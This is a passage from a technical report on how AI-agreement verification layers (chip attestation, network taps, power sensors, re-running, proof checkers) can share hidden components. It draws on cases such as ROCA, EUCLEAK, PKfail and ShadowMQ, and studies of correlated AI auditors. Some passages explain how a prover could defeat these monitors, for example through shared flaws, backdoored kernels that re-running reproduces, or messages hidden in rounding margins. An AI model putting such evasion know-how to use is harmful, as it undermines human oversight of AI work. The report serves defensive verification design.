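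Two vendors' chips can come to share parts at almost every step of design and production. A supplier may license the same core to both vendors, as code or as finished layout. Cores can contain other cores, so a vendor may also get some indirectly, as happens with software libraries. The two vendors may use the same ready-made gates and memory blocks, and a design tool may add the same test circuits to both chips. After the chips are made, both vendors may load the same firmware or even the same key onto them.

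The buyer cannot see which licensed circuits and firmware a chip contains. Suppliers often encrypt their code, so even the chip company's engineers cannot read it, and licences may forbid the company to reveal what it bought. Layout tools can also mix a licensed circuit's gates with those of neighbouring circuits, so even an expert who opens the package and photographs the silicon sees no border between them.

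### ROCA: weak keys from one library

Infineon, a German chip maker, sells security chips that store cryptographic keys and sign data with them. It also offers a library of cryptographic functions to run on the chips. Other companies build both into smart cards, passports and login tokens under their own names.

In autumn 2017 researchers disclosed ROCA, a flaw in an Infineon library function that generated keys for RSA, a common method of encryption and signing. An RSA key has a public half, which anyone may see, and a private half, which should be impractical to work out from the public one. According to CRoCS's *ROCA*, the discoverers' own account, the keys from Infineon's function had a particular structure that made it possible to calculate the private half from the public half.

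The function was in TPMs as well as cards and tokens. Microsoft, Google, HP, Lenovo and Fujitsu warned their customers, and SecurityWeek reported that Gemalto smart cards were also affected. The Estonian Information System Authority's *Estonia Offers Recommendations in the Light of eID Vulnerability* (2018) counts at least a billion affected chips worldwide and 800,000 flawed Estonian identity cards, whose holders an attacker could in theory have impersonated. Hackaday's *Bad RSA Library Leaves Millions Of Keys Vulnerable* gives a figure of about 760,000, of which 750,000 were Estonian, because it counts the weak keys the researchers had found rather than the chips that could produce them.

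Devices with the flaw had held two respected security certifications, FIPS 140-2 and Common Criteria, since at least 2012. FIPS 140-2 is a US government standard for cryptographic products. Common Criteria is an international scheme in which accredited laboratories examine products in detail.

An attacker needed only the public key, which a device normally shares so that others can check its signatures. If a network tap and a power-recording unit had both signed their reports with keys from this function, the prover might have forged reports from both without touching either device.

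### EUCLEAK: a flaw that passed about 80 evaluations

Seven years later, *EUCLEAK* (Roche, 2024) showed that a second function in Infineon's library was flawed. The time taken by one step in creating a signature varied slightly with secret values, so someone with the device in hand could measure the differences and recover its private key.

Roche recovered keys from a Feitian smart card and a YubiKey 5, a popular login token. He found signs of the same weakness in two newer Infineon products, one of them a TPM, and concluded that every Infineon security chip running the library was probably vulnerable. Infineon neither confirmed nor denied this, but it wrote a fix. Swissbit's *Security Advisory SB-2024-01* added another brand of login token to the known affected products.

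The flaw had been in certified products for about 14 years. Roche counts about 80 Common Criteria evaluations of the affected chips between 2010 and 2024, all at one of the scheme's two highest levels of testing for resistance to attack. The laboratories could read the library's source code, while Roche had to work out what the library did without it.

If each of the 80 evaluations had an independent 5% chance of finding the flaw, the chance that all of them would miss it was less than 2%. More likely, the evaluators shared a blind spot. Roche knew of no earlier attack of this kind on the algorithm Infineon used, and a 2020 paper he quotes had called the algorithm safe. Many of the evaluations also covered code that a laboratory had seen before. One version of the library appears in the certificates of at least three chip models.

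Some companies avoided the flaw because they used Infineon's chips without its library. Roche notes that large card makers such as Thales, IDEMIA and G+D usually write their own. Feitian said its current products also contain its own library, and Roche partly confirmed this by examining a newer device. Yubico, which makes the YubiKey, was already replacing Infineon's library when Roche contacted it, and finished on 6 May 2024, 17 days after that contact. Two products with the same chip can have different flaws, so an auditor has to record the library as well as the chip.

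A different library can have its own flaw. In 2021 Roche's company, NinjaLab, had reported a similar weakness in the signing function of a chip from Infineon's rival NXP, which Google used in a login token. The two flaws were separate, so a prover facing one device with each chip would have needed two attacks. The NXP attack also took about ten hours with the device, compared with a few minutes for Infineon's. But a team with the skills and equipment for one attack would have had a good start on the other.

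Infineon had a working fix by late July 2024, but it had not yet passed certification when Roche published his findings on 3 September. Most devices already in use could not receive it. Yubico does not allow firmware updates on its tokens, and Roche expected the great majority of affected chips to stay vulnerable until their owners replaced them.

Some TPMs were an exception. heise online's *EUCLEAK* reported that Germany's Federal Office for Information Security had issued three new certificates for Infineon TPMs with corrected software. A spokesperson for the office said that these products pass through complex supply chains and that manufacturers inform their own customers. A verifier at the end of such a chain would learn of a flaw only if every company along it passed on the warning. The attack requires physical access, but as with the TPM flaws, that would give the verifier little protection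 from the prover.

### MegaRAC: firmware for managing servers

Most servers contain a baseboard management controller (BMC), a small separate computer that lets administrators remotely restart the server, update its firmware or install an operating system. Many server makers license the BMC's firmware instead of writing their own. One widely used product is MegaRAC, from the American firmware supplier AMI.

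In March 2025 the security company Eclypsium disclosed CVE-2024-54085, a flaw in MegaRAC that let an attacker bypass the login and take control of the server. SecurityWeek's *Critical AMI BMC Vulnerability Exposes Servers to Disruption, Takeover* reported that the flaw had been confirmed in servers from HPE, Asus, ASRock and Lenovo. On 25 June CISA (2025) added the flaw to its list of exploited vulnerabilities. It was the first BMC flaw on the list, according to Eclypsium's *A Historic First*.

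The full number of affected brands is less certain. SecurityWeek names eleven companies with AMI's BMC firmware in their devices, including Nvidia, Dell and the Chinese companies Huawei and Inspur. But Dell said its servers were unaffected because it uses its own management system, according to BeyondMachines' *Critical authentication bypass vulnerability in AMI MegaRAC BMC software*. An auditor who relied on a list of AMI's customers would have wrongly recorded Dell's servers as sharing the firmware.

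AMI's fix reached customers only after each server maker built it into its own firmware. HPE released an update in March for its Cray XD670, a system for AI and scientific computing, and Lenovo followed on 17 April. Asus released updates for four motherboards only shortly before CISA's warning in June, according to GIXtools' *AMI MegaRAC authentication bypass flaw is being exploitated, CISA warns*.

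Researchers had already examined the MegaRAC firmware closely before the new flaw was found, though accounts of the flaw mention no certification that should have caught it. Eclypsium had reported other flaws in the firmware in 2022 and 2023, and the new one resembled a login bypass from 2023. When SecurityWeek reported the new flaw, investigators did not yet know whether AMI's earlier fix had been incomplete.

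According to Eclypsium, operators of AI data centres use baseboard management controllers (BMCs) to monitor the temperature and power use of their AI chips. The trusted cluster on which a verifier repeats parts of the declared training would probably have BMCs too. Even if the cluster's servers were a different brand from the prover's, they could run the same BMC firmware.

### PKfail: a test key that nobody replaced

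AMI also supplies code from which computer makers build boot firmware, the software that runs first when a computer starts. The firmware's Secure Boot feature rejects any operating system without an approved signature. Whoever holds a master key, the Platform Key, can change the list of approved signers, so each manufacturer should create its own and keep the private half secret. AMI's code came with a test key for development, and some manufacturers left it in products they shipped.

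Binarly's *PKfail* (2024) searched tens of thousands of firmware images from roughly the previous decade and found 22 such keys. More than 10% of the images contained one, and the affected images came from almost 850 devices. The oldest dated from May 2012 and the newest from June 2024, a month before the report.

The private half of one key had been public on GitHub for at least four months, in a file protected by a four-character password. Binarly found this key in 364 products, from gaming laptops to server motherboards, sold by seven companies including Dell, Intel, Lenovo and Supermicro. Anyone with the leaked key and administrator access to one of these machines could have made it accept their own boot software. A prover would have that access on its own servers.

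Secure Boot was checking signatures correctly, but with a test key that manufacturers should have replaced. According to the CERT Coordination Center's *Insecure Platform Key (PK) used in UEFI system firmware signature* (2024), the firmware compares a signature with the keys it stores but does not check whether those keys should be there. Some of the test keys were labeled "DO NOT TRUST", but no automatic check kept them out of finished products.

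The problem had been publicly known since 2016. Binarly found that the number of affected firmware images fell between 2017 and 2020 and then rose again. In 2019, a service that distributes firmware updates for Linux began searching firmware for the warning label, but the search missed the key when it was stored in compressed form.

AMI told the CERT Coordination Center that it provides test keys for development, not production. Its competitor Phoenix Technologies said that all independent firmware suppliers had had the same problem "at one time or another". Users later submitted firmware to Binarly's free checking service, and TechSpot reported that test keys also turned up in firmware from Phoenix and another supplier, Insyde. By September 2024 the service had found test keys in 791 of 10,095 firmware images, or about 8%, according to Candid.Technology's *PKfail flaw now affects 972 devices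 and 791 firmware*. The affected products included medical devices, cash machines and voting machines.

A bill of materials might show that two servers contain AMI's firmware, but not whether their makers replaced the test key. If both did, a leak of that key would endanger neither server. To find out, an auditor would have to compare the public halves of the two servers' keys, which are stored in the firmware.

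Companies can also make the same design choice without sharing any parts. The TEE.fail attack of October 2025, described in SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys*, affected Intel, AMD and Nvidia. Intel's and AMD's TEEs used the same type of memory encryption, and Nvidia's GPU attestation relied on the processor's TEE. An auditor who traced dependencies could have found Nvidia's reliance on the processor, but comparing parts would not have revealed the design choice that Intel and AMD had in common.

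### Caliptra: one open core for many chips

Infineon's customers shared a closed library that only the company and its evaluators could read. In 2022, Microsoft, AMD, Google and Nvidia established Caliptra, an open-source root of trust that chip makers can build into processors, AI chips and storage drives. Caliptra gives each chip an identity and records the software that the chip starts, so that the chip can produce attestations.

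The CHIPS Alliance, an industry group for open hardware, publishes the core's design code and firmware. According to its *Caliptra* (2025), anyone may use the core or contribute to it, but the four founders decide major technical questions by a three-quarters vote.

*Caliptra 2.1* (Bryankel, 2025), written for Microsoft, gives two reasons for sharing the core. Outsiders can check its security claims, which they cannot do with a closed design, and companies can concentrate their testing on one core instead of spreading it over many of uneven quality. The Open Compute Project, which promotes shared designs for data-centre hardware, quoted Google's Partha Ranganathan as saying that the community could "collectively harden" a block that everyone could trust in many kinds of chip.

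An AI agreement would add a third reason. If chip makers declared which version of Caliptra they used, an auditor would know which devices overlapped and could choose others. With closed cores, two brands may share a design without anyone outside the companies knowing.

The founders planned for wide use. SemiAnalysis' *Caliptra*, written after the project was announced, predicted that Microsoft and Google would require the core in every computing, networking, memory and storage chip supplied to their data centres. In October 2025 Bryankel described "broad adoption", and ABI Research's *How Open-Source Frameworks Are Quietly Displacing Proprietary Security IP Blocks* says that cloud companies increasingly build Caliptra into their hardware.

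More companies had joined the work by late 2026. A CHIPS Alliance (2026) conference programme for that October lists talks on Caliptra by engineers from all four founders and from other companies, including Marvell, Samsung and NXP. But neither the programme nor Bryankel's post names a chip on sale that contains the core, so a buyer could not use them to tell whether two particular chips both contain Caliptra.

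### What reviewers check

The founders' engineers test each release of Caliptra, and outside firms use formal verification, which proves mathematically that a circuit has certain properties. Security companies also review each release under a scheme run by the Open Compute Project. Caliptra's developers publish the test programs and a report on how much of the design the tests cover, so others can repeat the work.

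Bryankel describes these reviews but not their findings, and mentions no flaws in the core. This is weak evidence that the core has none, because the post is a release announcement, not a security report. The 2026 conference programme suggests that the early tests had gaps, because it describes wider testing of several circuits for version 2.2, including the encryption and random-number circuits and the small processor that runs Caliptra's firmware.

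That processor, VeeR, is its own open project, so a chip maker could use it without Caliptra. Two chips with different roots of trust might then still contain the same processor. Caliptra 2.1 also includes Adams Bridge, a set of circuits for signatures and key exchange that should withstand future quantum computers.

Caliptra has also taken on more jobs, although the CHIPS Alliance calls its scope "deliberately minimalistic" in the specification. A narrow scope makes the core easier to adopt and review. Version 1.0 handled identity and kept a record of the chip's software. Version 2.1 can also manage the encryption keys of storage drives, and has 1,640,145 logic gates. At the 2026 conference, engineers from Marvell and Altera were due to present a plan to make Caliptra the only source of encryption keys for all the circuits in a chip. This could replace several improvised arrangements with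 one that experts have checked, but a single flaw in the core could then expose much more.

### Vetted open designs and the cost of sharing them

Baker and colleagues call for engineers to develop highly vetted, open-source hardware designs for secure boot, TEEs and tamper protection, and for makers of leading AI chips to adopt them. Caliptra covers part of this list. An open design would be particularly useful between rival states, because each could have its own experts read the code instead of relying on a closed circuit designed by the other side's companies. The states would still need to confirm that the finished chip matches the code, which Baker and colleagues list as an unsolved problem.

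The drawback is that a flaw in the open core would be in every chip that used it. If the AI chips, the network taps and the power meters all contained Caliptra, the core alone could be a risk group for the three technical layers. If the chip maker had allowed for updates, they could fix the core's firmware but not its circuits. A prover with advanced AI could also search the published design for flaws at leisure.

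Closed designs may overlap without anyone knowing, so two devices with closed cores would not necessarily be safer than two that share an open core. If every closed core has a 5% chance of a serious defect and one pair of devices in five secretly shares a core, both devices in a pair are defective about 1.2% of the time on average, compared with 0.25% if no pair shared a core. An open core used in both devices would then be as safe if its own chance of a serious defect were about 1.2%. The one in five is only an illustration, because nobody knows how often closed roots of trust from different brands are the same.

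Manufacturers can share a design without sharing keys. PKfail was dangerous because many manufacturers never replaced a key that came with the code. If each maker of Caliptra chips signed firmware with its own key, a stolen key would endanger only that maker's chips. Each maker also has to connect the core to the rest of its chip, and a mistake there would usually affect only its own products.

Baker and colleagues ask for open designs in AI chips, but they don't ask for the devices that check those chips to use the same design. A verifier could therefore accept Caliptra in the AI chips and require a different root of trust in the taps and meters. The AI chips handle the prover's secrets and would benefit most from a well-tested core. Ideally the second design would also be open, so that both states could inspect it. It would need its own developers, tests and reviews, which would probably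 be the main expense.

The second design would help much less if it borrowed Caliptra's circuits. About 62% of Caliptra's gates are in the circuits that perform cryptography or store and move keys. These circuits are hard to write well, so a second team would be tempted to copy them. The second team would also need reviewers who use different methods, because about 80 evaluations under one scheme all missed EUCLEAK.

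## Where the layers of an AI verification system could overlap

Requiring the taps and meters to use a different root of trust from the AI chips would remove one likely overlap. Others would remain, because every device also needs firmware, an operating system and encryption, and the computers that repeat the prover's work also need AI software. Nobody has designed most of this equipment in enough detail to list its parts, so a map of the overlaps has to combine a few published designs with inference from similar products.

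### The parts each layer needs

GPU kernels and machine-learning frameworks are the two kinds of component specific to AI. Kernels are the short programs that do the arithmetic on a graphics processor (GPU), the most common type of AI chip. Developers build and run models in a framework, such as PyTorch, which usually selects the kernels.

In the table, "stated" means a published design or analysis names the part, and "inferred" means the layer would probably need it, judging by how similar equipment works.

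| Part | Attestation by AI chips | Network tap and its analysis | Sensors and re-running | Checker for cryptographic proofs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Root of trust | Stated | Inferred | Inferred | Inferred |
| Firmware | Stated | Stated | Stated | Inferred |
| Operating system | Stated | Stated | Stated | Inferred |
| Encryption library | Inferred | Inferred | Stated, if the recorded traffic is encrypted | Inferred |
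| GPU kernels | Stated | Stated | Stated | Not needed |
| Machine-learning framework | Inferred | Inferred | Stated | Not needed |
| Proof library | Not needed | Not needed | Not needed | Stated |

The entries for firmware and operating systems come from Baker and colleagues, who list what has to be secure in every technical layer and say that the layers' common security problems "may be amenable to shared solutions". Sharing solutions would save a great deal of work. Linux, for instance, has millions of lines of code, and researchers have found over 1,000 vulnerabilities in it in recent years. One expert interviewed by Baker and colleagues was confident that KVM, an open-source hypervisor much smaller than Linux, would suit even high-stakes uses after extensive auditing. A hypervisor divides one computer into several isolated ones. But if every layer ran on the same audited hypervisor, a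 flaw the auditors missed would be in all of them.

The layers might share a trusted computing cluster. In Baker and colleagues' designs, such a cluster analyses the samples from the network taps, and the sensor layer probably needs one to repeat the declared work. The on-chip layer could also use one to examine the chips' signed records, although the chips' own system software or a TEE could do this instead. Scher and Thiergart call mutually trusted computing infrastructure "a tall order", so two states might well build only one cluster. A fault in it could then corrupt the findings of all three layers, however different the chips, taps and meters were.

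A careful design can avoid some of these parts. The gateway in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* computes a hash of all the data entering or leaving a data centre. Optical splitters let the prover see exactly what the verifier receives, and no processor in the device has to be trusted by both sides. But the gateway only collects evidence, so a separate cluster has to replay the recorded work, and that cluster could contain the parts the gateway avoids. It also has to decrypt the recordings if the data centre encrypts its internal traffic.

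The proof checker needs the fewest AI components. In *Seal, Then Sample* (2026), a checker running on an ordinary processor, without the model's weights, took 46 seconds to confirm a proof about a model with 70 billion parameters. The prover took almost 14 hours to produce the proof, which covered a sample of five of the calculation's 163 sections.

The other layers may all end up depending on NVIDIA's chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes NVIDIA's H100 as the most relevant chip today for on-chip attestation, because its trusted execution environment is on the AI chip itself. The measurements in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) come from an NVIDIA H200. The sensor that measures supply current is a separate device, but the verifier still has to know what reading the declared work should produce. Baker and colleagues suggest finding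 this out by running the work on similar hardware, and warn that a backdoor in that hardware could distort the result.

### Why re-running a workload calls for matching software

Computers round numbers as they calculate, so the order of additions can change a sum. If a computer keeps only three digits, 100 + 0.4 gives 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 gives 101. A GPU splits long sums among many circuits, and both its kernels and its wiring affect the order.

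*Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (Cooper, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) explains that the same model, prompt and software can give different answers on different GPUs. Tiny differences in the GPUs' calculations can change which word the model picks next.

Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, found that results agreed to the last bit when runs used the same GPU model, software and kernel versions, number format, division of work among chips and number of simultaneous requests. Different cards of the same GPU model gave identical results, but major updates to the kernel library changed the AI model's internal values by 1–5%. Some kernels add partial results in whatever order they finish, so even the same chip can give different results on repeated runs. Cankaya found this only in a few kernels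 for compressed models.

Systems built for reproducible results have similar limits. *BlockLock* (2026) guarantees them only within one combination of hardware and software, and treats each type of GPU as a separate case. *Vosti* (2026) fixes the kernels for a given model and environment, and relies on the Triton compiler to translate them correctly.

The easiest way for a verifier to match the prover's results is to run the prover's kernels on the prover's type of chip. But a match shows only that two copies of the same system did the same thing. If a kernel departed from its description on certain data, the verifier's copy would too. Baker and colleagues describe a related trick, in which the declared training code copies in finished weights hidden in the data instead of training the model. Re-running that code would reproduce the false result, so they also want the verifier to examine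 the code.

A verifier could instead use different software and accept small discrepancies. Cankaya warns that a prover could exploit this margin to hide messages in a model's outputs or to do undeclared work alongside the declared work. *EigenAI* (2026), which describes a service that settles disputes by re-running a model, rejects approximate matches because a stray bit would make an innocent difference look like cheating.

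### Matching results without matching software

Baker and colleagues list six obstacles to repeating a finished model's work exactly and consider them all solvable. The last column of the table is inferred from the remedies they propose.

| Obstacle | Remedy | What both sides would need in common |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberate randomness | Record the seeds, the numbers from which random choices are generated | The seeds and the method of generating numbers from them |
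| Requests that affect how the model handles other requests | Repeat whole batches of requests | The recorded batch |
| Rounding that depends on the order of additions | Use whole numbers, or computers that always add in the same order | A number format, or possibly the same hardware |
| Numbers too large to store | Handle them in a way that does not depend on order | A written rule |
| Different rounding methods | Agree on one method | A written rule |
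| Hardware errors | Repeat calculations that disagree | Nothing |

Most of these remedies require common rules but not common code, so two teams could write separate programs from the same rules. A bug or backdoor in one program would then show up as a mismatch, but an error in the rules would still affect both. The prover would also have to follow the rules when it first ran the model, which might slow its work.

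*Deterministic, Reproducible Inference in Exact Integer Arithmetic* (2026) demonstrates the whole-number approach. A language model gave bit-for-bit identical results on ARM and x86 processors, which have different instruction sets. Its top-ranked next word matched the reference version's in 509 of 512 cases. Baker and colleagues' list covers only running finished models, not training them, though they note that Google trained its first Gemini model on fully deterministic infrastructure.

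Cooper and colleagues kept ordinary arithmetic but made every GPU add numbers in the same order. The model's linear layers, which do most of its arithmetic, then gave identical results on three generations of NVIDIA GPUs. The test did not show whether chips from other companies would agree.

Cankaya's program runs on an ordinary processor instead of a GPU and predicts every bit of the results from four NVIDIA GPU models. It could expose a GPU that departs from its expected behaviour. However, it is not fully independent, because Cankaya copied the results of some functions, such as exponentials, from real GPUs into lookup tables. If the GPU circuit for one of those functions were faulty, the table would contain the same fault.

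Exact agreement between devices without backdoors would also strengthen Baker and colleagues' check for backdoors, in which the verifier runs the same computation on devices from different suppliers. Any difference in the results would then be suspicious. Without exact agreement, a small change made by a backdoor could be mistaken for ordinary rounding differences in the last digits.

### A hypothetical system with four parts

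Overlaps between pairs of layers can combine, as in a hypothetical system with a root of trust (R), an encryption library (T), a set of GPU kernels (K) and the Linux operating system (L).

| Layer | Parts |
|---|---|
| Attestation by the AI chips | R, T, K |
| Network tap | T, L |
| Re-running workloads | K, L |

This analysis assumes that a flaw in any part defeats every layer containing it, which is pessimistic because many flaws would do less damage. No part is in all three layers, so no single flaw defeats the system. Flaws in both parts of any of four pairs do defeat it, and these pairs are the minimal risk groups: T and K, T and L, K and L, and R and L. Flaws in both R and T don't defeat the system, because re-running uses neither part.

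If the prover has an independent 2% chance of knowing a usable flaw in each part, it can defeat all three layers about 0.16% of the time. If the layers had the same number of parts but shared none, the figure would be about 0.009%.

Now suppose an auditor discovers that the computers re-running the workloads send their logs through T. Every layer then depends on T, so T forms a risk group by itself, and the chance of total failure rises thirteenfold, to about 2.1%. An auditor who looked only at the parts that do the re-running would have missed this dependency, because sending logs seems incidental to the check.

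Some replacements help less than they appear to. In the original system, giving the tap a different encryption library leaves the chance of total failure at 0.16%, because the new library forms a risk group with K. Giving the tap a different operating system lowers the chance to 0.12%. Counting shared parts would make the two replacements look equally good, so an auditor has to work out the risk groups again after each proposed change.

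### ShadowMQ: unsafe code copied between AI servers

AI software has already had an overlap of this kind. To repeat a prover's work, a verifier would probably need an inference server, a program that runs finished models and answers requests. In October 2024, Meta fixed a flaw in its Llama Stack software, which accepted data over a network connection without checking who had sent it. It then unpacked the data with pickle, a Python feature that can run code contained in the data.

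Oligo Security, which had reported the flaw, then found the same unsafe pattern in vLLM, SGLang, NVIDIA's TensorRT-LLM, Modular's Max Server and Microsoft's Sarathi-Serve. The Hacker News (2025) covered the company's findings, titled *ShadowMQ*, that November. SGLang's faulty file began with the words "Adapted from vLLM", and Max Server had borrowed from both vLLM and SGLang. The evidence of copying is weaker for TensorRT-LLM. NVIDIA's developers may have independently chosen the same convenient function, whose documentation gave little warning of the danger.

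vLLM and NVIDIA fixed their programs in May 2025 and Modular followed in June. When Oligo Security published its report, more than a year after Meta's fix, SGLang's repairs were incomplete and Sarathi-Serve was still vulnerable. SGLang's listed users included xAI, Google Cloud, the University of California, Berkeley, and Tsinghua University in Beijing, so organisations in rival countries had adopted the same software.

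If a prover had used vLLM and the verifier had chosen SGLang to be independent, both would have had the flaw, and comparing package names would not have revealed it. The prover could have exploited the flaw only if it could send data to the vulnerable connection, which a well-isolated cluster should prevent.

A later flaw in vLLM involved code inherited from other projects. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-22778*, an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, vLLM's reply to an invalid image revealed where data lay in its memory. An attacker could combine this leak with a flaw in an image decoder from the media libraries OpenCV and FFmpeg to run code on the server. A verifier that only repeated work on text could leave the decoder out. To repeat work on images, it might need the same decoder as the prover, because different decoders can produce slightly different pixels from the same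 file, which can change the model's results.

### Cryptographic methods common to every layer

Two devices can have separately written encryption libraries and still use the same algorithm. The Heartbleed bug in OpenSSL did not affect GnuTLS because GnuTLS has different code, but a mathematical weakness in a signature method that both libraries use would affect both.

In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced that researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in "some of the cryptography that protects the internet" while testing unreleased AI models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and have always existed. The companies said the weaknesses are not an immediate threat to the public and do not affect the US standards agency NIST's post-quantum standards, which rely on different mathematics.

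The companies did not name the affected algorithms, and they are not publishing their methods or the exact dates of discovery. Outsiders therefore cannot tell from the statement whether verification equipment would use any of these algorithms. If one of them is a common signature algorithm, a prover who knows the weakness might be able to forge reports from every layer that relies on that algorithm.

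Some parties may also know more about the weaknesses than others. Anthropic and OpenAI, which would probably be provers under an AI agreement, have told the US government what they found. A foreign verifier might not know which signatures to distrust, but it could still follow the public advice to move to the post-quantum standards. Both companies plan to move their own systems by mid-2027.

Moving every layer to the same new algorithm would still leave them with a shared dependency, and new algorithms can also fail. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) describes an AI-discovered attack that significantly weakened HAWK, a signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers, though no system in use was affected. A verifier could require each record to carry two valid signatures based on different mathematics, so that a prover would have to break both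 methods to forge a record.

### AI models as shared authors and auditors

Companies that never copy each other's code may still use the same AI model to write their own. Oligo Security warns that tools such as ChatGPT tend to repeat common examples, whether or not those examples are safe. Even different models may make the same mistakes, as Ron and colleagues' coding agents did. A bill of materials would not normally show which model wrote a component.

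Using several AI models to audit the code may add less protection than their number suggests. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families, mainly on whether one sentence follows from another. The correct answer was whatever most of 100 people had chosen. On the main set of 1,000 questions, a majority vote of the models was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. A majority vote of independent judges with the same individual error patterns would have been right about 94% of the time. All nine models were wrong on 51 questions; if their errors were independent, the expected number would be less than one.

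The nine models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which makes the panel equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. Adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise this above 2.6. Kohli attributes only 7% of the panel's shortfall to some questions being harder than others. But the study measured difficulty by how much people disagreed, and a question that is easy for people may still be hard for every model.

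*SynthAVE* (2026) reports a similar result for a different task, checking labels on products for sale. Its 21 combinations of models and prompts were worth about 2.6 independent judges. Errors correlated at 0.53 between judges from the same family and 0.34 between judges from different families. By the same formula, two judges from the same family are worth 1.3 independent judges and two from different families are worth 1.5, so mixing families helps only a little. Unlike Kohli's panel, this one did better than every individual judge.

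Models may also favour answers from their own family. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) compared four families of openly available models in 9,312 judgments. After correcting for answer quality, it found that each family favoured its own answers by 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points.

None of these three studies asked models to look for security flaws, so their numbers may not apply to code audits. An auditor's independence matters more for the flaws it misses than for those it reports, because engineers can confirm reported flaws themselves. If one model wrote the software for both the tap and the power meter, and a related model audited both, a blind spot the models share could leave an unreported flaw in each device.

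The companies that make leading AI models are also likely provers, so a verifier that used one of their models as an auditor would have to trust the company it was inspecting. Scher and Thiergart suggest that a mutually trusted AI system could test models without revealing their secrets, but they expect this to require favourable advances in AI. If the same system also analysed network samples and power readings, it would be another component shared by every technical layer.

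People could repeat the most important checks. Ghanem and Al-Bander note that a human reviewer shares no components with the AI system, though the same cases may be difficult for both.

### What the personnel-based layers avoid

Most of the overlaps in the first table do not affect whistleblower programmes, interviews or intelligence work. An employee can tell an inspector about a hidden training run without a sound root of trust or matching GPU kernels. The employee's own computer might contain a backdoor, however, which is partly why Baker and colleagues propose regular visits to a building secured by the verifier.

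The layers are not completely separate. In one proposed procedure, the prover loads its declarations onto a personal computer for employees to check, and the verifier hashes them to confirm that they match the declarations made elsewhere. That computer needs an operating system, and the network tap might use the same hash method. If the prover could make two different declarations with the same hash, it could show one to employees and the other to the verifier. Employees would still avoid this problem by speaking to an inspector in person.

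Intelligence agencies may benefit from flaws that weaken the other layers. Baker and colleagues point out that better security could make AI systems harder to spy on electronically, so fixing a shared library might strengthen the technical layers but weaken the intelligence layer.

Whistleblowing and interviews also depend on the same employees. A small, loyal team that kept its work secret could defeat both, and a flaw shared by several technical layers would make such a team easier to assemble. Baker and colleagues include the engineers who would circumvent the technical layers among the possible whistleblowers. One academic they interviewed estimated that the United States has 100 to 200 hardware security researchers, including graduate students, and perhaps a handful of groups that are very good at finding attacks. A prover who needed a separate hardware flaw for each layer would probably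 have to recruit more of these specialists, any of whom could report the evasion.

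## Finding out what a component is built from

To work out which layers share components, an auditor has to know what each device contains. The quickest source is the maker's own list of parts, but the list may have gaps, and a dishonest maker can falsify it. The auditor therefore also needs ways to examine the code and circuits directly.

### What a bill of materials records

A software bill of materials (SBOM) lists a program's components and the dependencies between them, in a form that other software can process. Most SBOMs use either the SPDX format from the Linux Foundation or the CycloneDX format from OWASP, a software security non-profit.

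An SBOM's contents depend on the stage at which a tool generates it. Some tools read the dependencies declared in a project's source code, some record what the build process fetches, and others examine the finished program. A list made from OpenSSH's source code, for example, would not include xz, and one made from a finished program may miss libraries loaded on demand.

CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026) lists what agencies from 14 countries agreed an SBOM should contain. For each component, the SBOM should give the name, version, producer, licence, dependencies, at least one standard identifier and a hash of the executable file. It should also state who made the SBOM, with which tool and at what stage of the build, and carry the author's digital signature.

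Several of the recommendations would help an auditor looking for shared parts. The list should include transitive dependencies, and its author should mark any missing detail as unknown or deliberately withheld. Makers should issue a new list with every release. CISA suggests listing code copied from another project as a separate component, so a vendored copy of the Brotli decoder would get its own entry.

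CISA wants buyers to be able to rule out a new flaw in a product if its software bill of materials (SBOM) does not name the faulty component. That works only if the SBOM is complete. The guidance is voluntary, although the EU's Cyber Resilience Act will require makers of digital products to prepare an SBOM. No Chinese agency took part in writing the guidance, so the United States and China would have to agree on their own minimum for what an SBOM must contain. They could still use the SPDX or CycloneDX format, which are both open international standards.

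Lists for hardware and cryptography are less standardized. A hardware bill of materials (HBOM) lists physical parts, and a cryptographic one (CBOM) lists the algorithms a product uses. CISA does not set minimum contents for either, but refers readers to Indian guidelines that cover both. An HBOM that lists only each chip's brand and model would not show that two chips contain the same root of trust. A CBOM could be useful sooner, because if Anthropic and OpenAI ever name the algorithms in which they found weaknesses, a verifier with CBOMs could quickly tell which devices use them.

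Even public source code does not guarantee a usable list of dependencies. Tamanna and Uddin (2026), in *What Is Under the Hood?*, ran a scanner on 904 public software projects for the construction industry, and it finished assessing only 494. Of those, 395 had at least one dependency with a published flaw, and two families of packages affected about 70% of the 395. An auditor using the same scanner would have found heavy sharing among the projects it finished assessing but learned nothing about the other 45%. A treaty could make a complete list a condition of accepting a device.

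### Why two scanners disagree about one product

Scanners compare an SBOM with public records of known flaws. *Hidden Dependencies and Component Variants in SBOM-Based Software Composition Analysis* (Rasheed, McPhee and colleagues, 2026) tested how popular scanners handle two common problems in Java software. Some programs use a library without declaring it, which works because another dependency brings it in. Others contain a copy of a library under a new name.

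For the first problem, Rasheed and colleagues wrote four small applications. Each depended on a library called lib1, which depended on an old version of Log4j with a known flaw. Three of the applications also used the faulty part of Log4j directly, without declaring it as a dependency, while the fourth never reached it.

They then gave the scanners a statement that the flaw did not affect lib1. Software makers issue such statements, in a format called VEX, to reduce false alarms. This one covered only lib1's own use of Log4j, so a scanner that correctly analyzed the applications' code would have kept its warnings for the first three and dropped the fourth.

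| Scanner | Applications flagged before the statement | Applications flagged after it | Correct results after it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grype | 4 | 4 | 3 of 4 |
| CVE-Bin-Tool | 4 | 4 | 3 of 4 |
| Trivy | 4 | 0 | 1 of 4 |

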